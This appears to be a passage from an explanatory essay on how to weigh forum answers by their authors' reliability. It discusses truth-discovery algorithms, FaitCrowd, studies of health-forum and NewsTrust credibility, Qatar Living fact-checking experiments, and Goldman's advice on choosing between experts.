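When the mistakes are scattered, the program identifies who knows tax without being told, and the two accountants can then outvote the three photographers. But if the mistakes are shared, it identifies the photographers as the experts, and repeating the steps only reinforces this result. The next time the groups disagree, it will assign a probability of more than 99 per cent to the photographers being right.

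If a moderator checks three of the four disputed questions and the program treats those answers as fixed, the accountants' weights rise enough for their answer to the fourth to prevail. Checking only two is not enough. Li and colleagues report that even a small set of known answers can improve such methods, and warn that starting with equal weights can make the result depend on the majority.

The survey's own example shows how much this matters. Three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians, and the survey's truth-discovery row has George Washington born in Virginia and Barack Obama in Hawaii. Only Source 2 says Hawaii, and only Source 3 says Washington was born in Maryland. Otherwise the two sources have matching records, since they agree with each other on three politicians and each agrees with Source 1 on one. A method that starts with equal weights and uses only these answers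 can't rank Source 2 above Source 3, so if it accepts Hawaii, it should accept Maryland too. Giving the method Washington's true birthplace would let it rank Source 2 higher.

It is also unclear how much a site gains from the extra computation. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) compared twelve methods and found that majority voting could mislead when sources depended on one another. Otherwise it lost only a little precision, and the other methods took 9 to 120 times as long.

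### A separate reliability for each topic

The basic procedure gives each author one reliability for everything, so Ana's good answers about lenses would raise her weight on tax. Ma, Li and colleagues (2015), in *FaitCrowd*, designed a method that estimates reliability by topic. Its inputs are the words of the questions and the answers that each source chose. It produces a topic for each question, a likely true answer, and each source's expertise on each topic. In the model, the probability q that a source gets a question right satisfies

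ln[q / (1 − q)] = ρe − b

Here e is the source's expertise on the question's topic and b is the question's difficulty. The factor ρ is the fraction of all questions on that topic that the source seems to have got right. The left side is the weight from the first table, so the model in effect learns a weight for each pair of source and question.

The program alternates between two steps. First it picks a topic and a true answer for each question, using the question's wording and its current estimates of the expertise of the people who answered. Then it adjusts its estimates of expertise and difficulty to fit those choices better.

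Ma and colleagues tested FaitCrowd on 2,103 multiple-choice questions from *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, which 37,029 people had answered through a phone app. The correct answers came from the television show. FaitCrowd got 3.99 per cent of the questions wrong, compared with 9.80 per cent for majority voting and 4.85 per cent for CATD, the best competing method, which gives each source a single reliability score. On the 44 hardest questions, FaitCrowd made 5 mistakes, CATD made 9 and majority voting made 23.

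Most of the improvement over majority voting therefore came from weighing sources at all, and a smaller part came from FaitCrowd's other features, such as topics. The gap between FaitCrowd and CATD might be narrower on other questions, because the researchers used the settings that gave the highest accuracy on these ones.

In one case, 25 people chose A, 12 chose B, 4 chose C and 7 chose D. FaitCrowd chose D, which was correct. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so the answer of someone who is right with probability q has weight ln[3q / (1 − q)] if all wrong answers are equally likely. If the people who chose A were right 30 per cent of the time on such questions, the seven who chose D would need to be right just over 45 per cent of the time to outweigh them.

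Sorting the questions by topic and running the older methods on each topic separately did not help much. Majority voting's error on the quiz rose slightly to 10.13 per cent and CATD's to 5.04 per cent. Ma and colleagues explain that dividing the data leaves too few answers per topic to judge anyone. A forum that keeps a separate score for tax has the same problem, so it needs shrinkage.

The factor ρ could be unfair to Ben, because a question he skipped lowers it as much as one he got wrong. The quiz is also easier than a forum in that the majority was right about 90 per cent of the time, so the program started from mostly correct answers. On a tax question where most photographers share a mistake, identifying the topic would not stop the program from repeating it.

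### Health and news communities

Mukherjee, Weikum and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2014), in *People on Drugs*, used an iterative program to combine the author, the wording of the post and a set of known answers. They collected 2.8 million posts by 15,000 members of the health forum healthboards.com and extracted statements that a drug has a certain side effect. The known answers, which covered some of these statements, came from the Mayo Clinic's website.

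1. It sets each member's trustworthiness to the share of that member's statements that it currently considers true.
2. It re-estimates each unlabelled statement from the trustworthiness of everyone who made it and the wording of their posts.
3. It adjusts how much each feature of the wording and the member's profile should count.

The program classified about 82 per cent of side effects correctly across six families of drugs, compared with about 58 per cent for counting how often members mentioned a side effect. A standard classifier with the same features, trained on the same known answers, reached about 78 per cent, so judging statements and members jointly added about four percentage points.

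These figures depend on an odd definition of truth, because the researchers counted only common side effects as true and everything else as false, including rare side effects that the Mayo Clinic lists. A member who correctly reported a rare reaction would lose trustworthiness. When the researchers also counted less common side effects as true, accuracy stayed above 80 per cent for five of the families but fell to 75 per cent for the anxiety drug alprazolam.

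The researchers also compared the members the program rated most trustworthy with those who had received the most thanks. Two judges read the members' posts and decided whom they would follow. They preferred the program's list for both drugs tested. The judges did not check the members' claims against medical sources, so the comparison measures credibility. The researchers warn that people may thank a member for being compassionate even when the member's information is wrong.

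Mukherjee and Weikum (2015), in *Leveraging Joint Interactions for Credibility Analysis in News Communities*, adapted the idea to NewsTrust, a site where members reviewed news articles. The program makes several predictions of an article's rating: one for each reviewer, one from the publisher, one from the writing style and one from the topics. It then takes a weighted average:

rating = Σ λᵢpᵢ / Σ λᵢ

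Here pᵢ is a prediction and λᵢ is its weight, which is larger for predictors that have made smaller errors. A reviewer's λ measures their expertise. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.41 for a method that gave the reviewers equal weight in its average.

However, the program is meant to predict the community's own rating. NewsTrust gave more weight to members with a higher level, which depended partly on their activity and on other members' feedback, so an "expert" in this model is someone who agrees with the site's leading members. On media and politics, the most trusted outlets included *The Nation* and *The Daily Show*, and the least trusted included Fox News. That ranking may reflect the members' politics as well as the outlets' accuracy. Ana's forum would have the same problem. If its leading members deduct everything, the program would label Ana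 an expert on tax, but not Ben.

### A test on checked forum answers

In *Fact Checking in Community Forums*, Mihaylova, Nakov and colleagues (2018) tested whether information about the author helps to identify true answers. They used Qatar Living, a forum for people who live in Qatar or plan to move there. Four annotators checked 249 answers to 71 factual questions against trustworthy outside sources, then discussed every answer until they agreed. They labelled 128 answers as true and put the other 121 in a second group.

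The researchers trained a classifier on one kind of evidence at a time. In each round, they held out one question and all its answers for testing. The table gives accuracy and mean average precision, which is higher when a method ranks true answers above the others.

| Evidence | Accuracy (per cent) | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Similar answers elsewhere on the forum | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Web pages about Qatar | 63.5 | 67.7 |
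| Words that signal certainty, opinion or feeling | 60.6 | 78.8 |
| Articles by the forum's trusted users | 60.2 | 74.5 |
| Word meanings learned from the forum | 59.4 | 75.6 |
| Length, punctuation, links and similar signs | 56.2 | 64.9 |
| Other answers in the same thread | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| Word meanings learned from Google News | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Author's activity | 42.6 | 69.0 |
| Categories the author posts in | 42.6 | 68.5 |
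| Relevance of the author's past answers | 28.9 | 67.4 |
| Calling every answer true | 51.4 | – |
| Order of posting | – | 63.8 |

All three kinds of information about the author did worse than calling every answer true. The researchers attribute this to their profiles, which recorded how many answers an author had posted, when, and in which categories, but not whether the author tended to be right. The measure of past quality came from a program that judged whether an answer addressed its question, which a false answer can also do. The researchers suggest building a profile from estimates of whether each of the author's past answers was true, but they did not test this.

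An accuracy of 28.9 per cent on a two-way choice is more likely an accident of the test than a sign that authors with relevant past answers are usually wrong. Holding out a thread full of true answers leaves fewer true ones to learn from, so a classifier with no useful information may lean towards the wrong label. When used for ranking, the author profiles did slightly better than the order of posting, so they may contain a little information.

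The sample is small, and the gap between the forum evidence and the web evidence is five answers out of 249, which could easily be due to chance. Only 22 of the 121 answers in the second group were plainly false. The others were partly true, true only under conditions that the author hadn't mentioned, uncertain, or not factual. The test therefore mostly measures how well a program can tell a clear, correct answer from a doubtful or incomplete one. That probably helped the evidence from wording, since 26 of the answers came from people who said they were unsure.

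Using similar answers elsewhere on the forum as evidence gave encouraging results, but its success depends on the subject. One question was how long a visitor can extend a visa, and the correct answer, six months, appeared in many threads. People who overstay a visa find out that they were wrong. But if most photographers never hear from the tax office, a search of Ana's forum would find plenty of support for her answer even if it were wrong.

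Later work on the same forum has not shown that author profiles help. In *Automatic Fact-Checking Using Context and Discourse Information*, Atanasova, Nakov and colleagues (2019) built a new system for the same 249 answers and left out author profiles. Its accuracy was 68.3 per cent, and fell to 54.2 per cent without evidence from the thread, the rest of the forum or how the parts of an answer relate to one another. The best combination in the 2018 study reached 72.3 per cent.

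*SemEval-2019 Task 8* (Mihaylova, Karadjov and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which teams sorted a larger set of answers into true, false and non-factual. None of the 11 teams beat the reported baseline of 83.0 per cent for always choosing the most common label, and the best reached 81.5. But the published counts for the test set, 231 non-factual answers out of 310, imply a baseline of 74.5 per cent, which two teams would have beaten. The winning system used the author's username as well as the answer, but the paper doesn't show whether the username helped.

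All these systems predate current language models, which can search official websites and read the rules. These models can probably check an answer far more accurately than was possible in 2019. They help less with author profiles that never recorded whether the author was right.

### When the author should count for little

The asker should rely less on the author when she can check the claim. Suppose she finds the tax office's guidance on the lens, which she would understand correctly 95 per cent of the time. Its weight is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, compared with 1.82 for Ben and 0.18 for Ana. If the guidance seems to rule out the deduction, a "yes" from Ana lowers the probability of "no" only from 95 to 94 per cent, so the asker doesn't need to look up anything about Ana.

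If the guidance seems to allow the deduction and Ben says no, the probability that the answer is yes is only 76 per cent. The sensible next step is to ask Ben which rule he has in mind. Estimates of reliability are most useful for claims that take a lot of work to check, and for deciding which claims to check first.

The author should also carry little weight when the account is new. For example, a "yes" from Dev moves an undecided asker only from 50 to 56 per cent. The weight is low because the asker knows little about Dev, which is no reason to think Dev is wrong. A site that hid answers from new accounts would have hidden Dev's correct answer about the camera. New accounts that promote a product are different, because the promotion is evidence of a motive.

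Finally, the author counts for less when the post gives reasons that a reader can examine. Suppose that 60 per cent of correct tax answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones cite a rule that the reader can find. A citation then has a weight of ln 3, or 1.10. If Dev cites a rule, the combined weight is 1.34 and Dev's answer is 79 per cent likely to be correct, close to Ben's 86. Adding the weights slightly overstates this probability, because people who know tax cite rules more often. If the author's score already reflected their citations, some of the evidence would count twice.

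You learn more from reading the cited rule than from noticing that a citation exists. Suppose an answer is right only if three separate claims in it are true, and an author's reliability is the chance that all three are. Ben's reliability of 0.86 then corresponds to a chance of about 0.95 that each claim is true, and Ana's 0.545 to about 0.82.

| Claims the reader has confirmed | Ben's answer | Ana's answer |
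|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.545 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Two | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Who wrote the post matters less with each claim the reader confirms, but the reader can only confirm claims that the post contains. Cleo could quote three rules accurately and leave out a fourth that makes her scheme illegal, so her honesty still matters after the reader has checked every sentence.

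### How a beginner can choose between experts

Often the asker can't follow the reasons. Suppose Ben and Farah, who are both accountants, disagree about the lens and each cites rules that she doesn't understand. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed this situation in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
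- how many other experts agree with each side
- what people who are able to judge experts think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

The arguments can help even if the novice can't judge their content. If Farah answers each of Ben's objections and Ben ignores hers, that is some evidence that she understands the question better. Goldman recognised that this evidence is indirect, since a quick and confident debater may simply be better at debating. This kind of evidence also favours Cleo, who writes like a professional.

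Goldman's point about the number of experts who agree matches the result of the copying calculation. A follower who would accept whatever a guru believes, true or not, adds nothing to the guru's word. Followers add evidence only if they are at least somewhat more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Ten accountants who trained at the same firm and repeat its view therefore do not count as ten separate opinions.

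Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can use them, even if they couldn't judge the answers when they were given, because many claims become checkable with time. Most people can't follow an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will happen, but they can see whether it happens on that date. Similarly, the asker may not be able to evaluate Ben's reading of the rules, but a member who followed his advice and was then audited by the tax office can report what happened.

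The remaining difficulty is that few members face an audit, and relying on credentials means trusting whoever awards them. Goldman claims only that a novice can sometimes have good reason to prefer one expert over another. If Ben and Farah have similar training, no stake in the answer and no checked history, the novice may have no such reason, and should pay for advice or ask the tax office.

### Is judging the source a fallacy?

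A common objection is that the truth of a claim doesn't depend on who makes it. Logic textbooks warn against rejecting a claim because of its origin (the genetic fallacy) and against attacking the speaker instead of the argument (ad hominem). On this view, the asker should judge each post only by its content.

The objection is right about arguments. If Cleo writes that the law covers only paid work, that the asker's work was all unpaid that year, and that she therefore can't deduct the lens, the conclusion follows from the premises no matter who employs Cleo.

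When readers can't check a premise, they have to rely on the author's honesty and knowledge. A bare "yes, you can" from Ana contains no argument to assess. In court, the fact that a witness was paid by one side, or stood too far away to see, is relevant evidence for the same reason. Douglas Walton, who proposed the six questions about expert opinion, also argued on these grounds that personal criticism can be reasonable.

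The calculation with three claims shows where the objection stops applying. The author's reliability should affect only the claims that the reader hasn't confirmed. A reader who has confirmed all of Dev's claims and still prefers Ana's answer because of her points commits the fallacy. But if Dev writes only "no", the asker has almost nothing to go on except what she knows about Dev.
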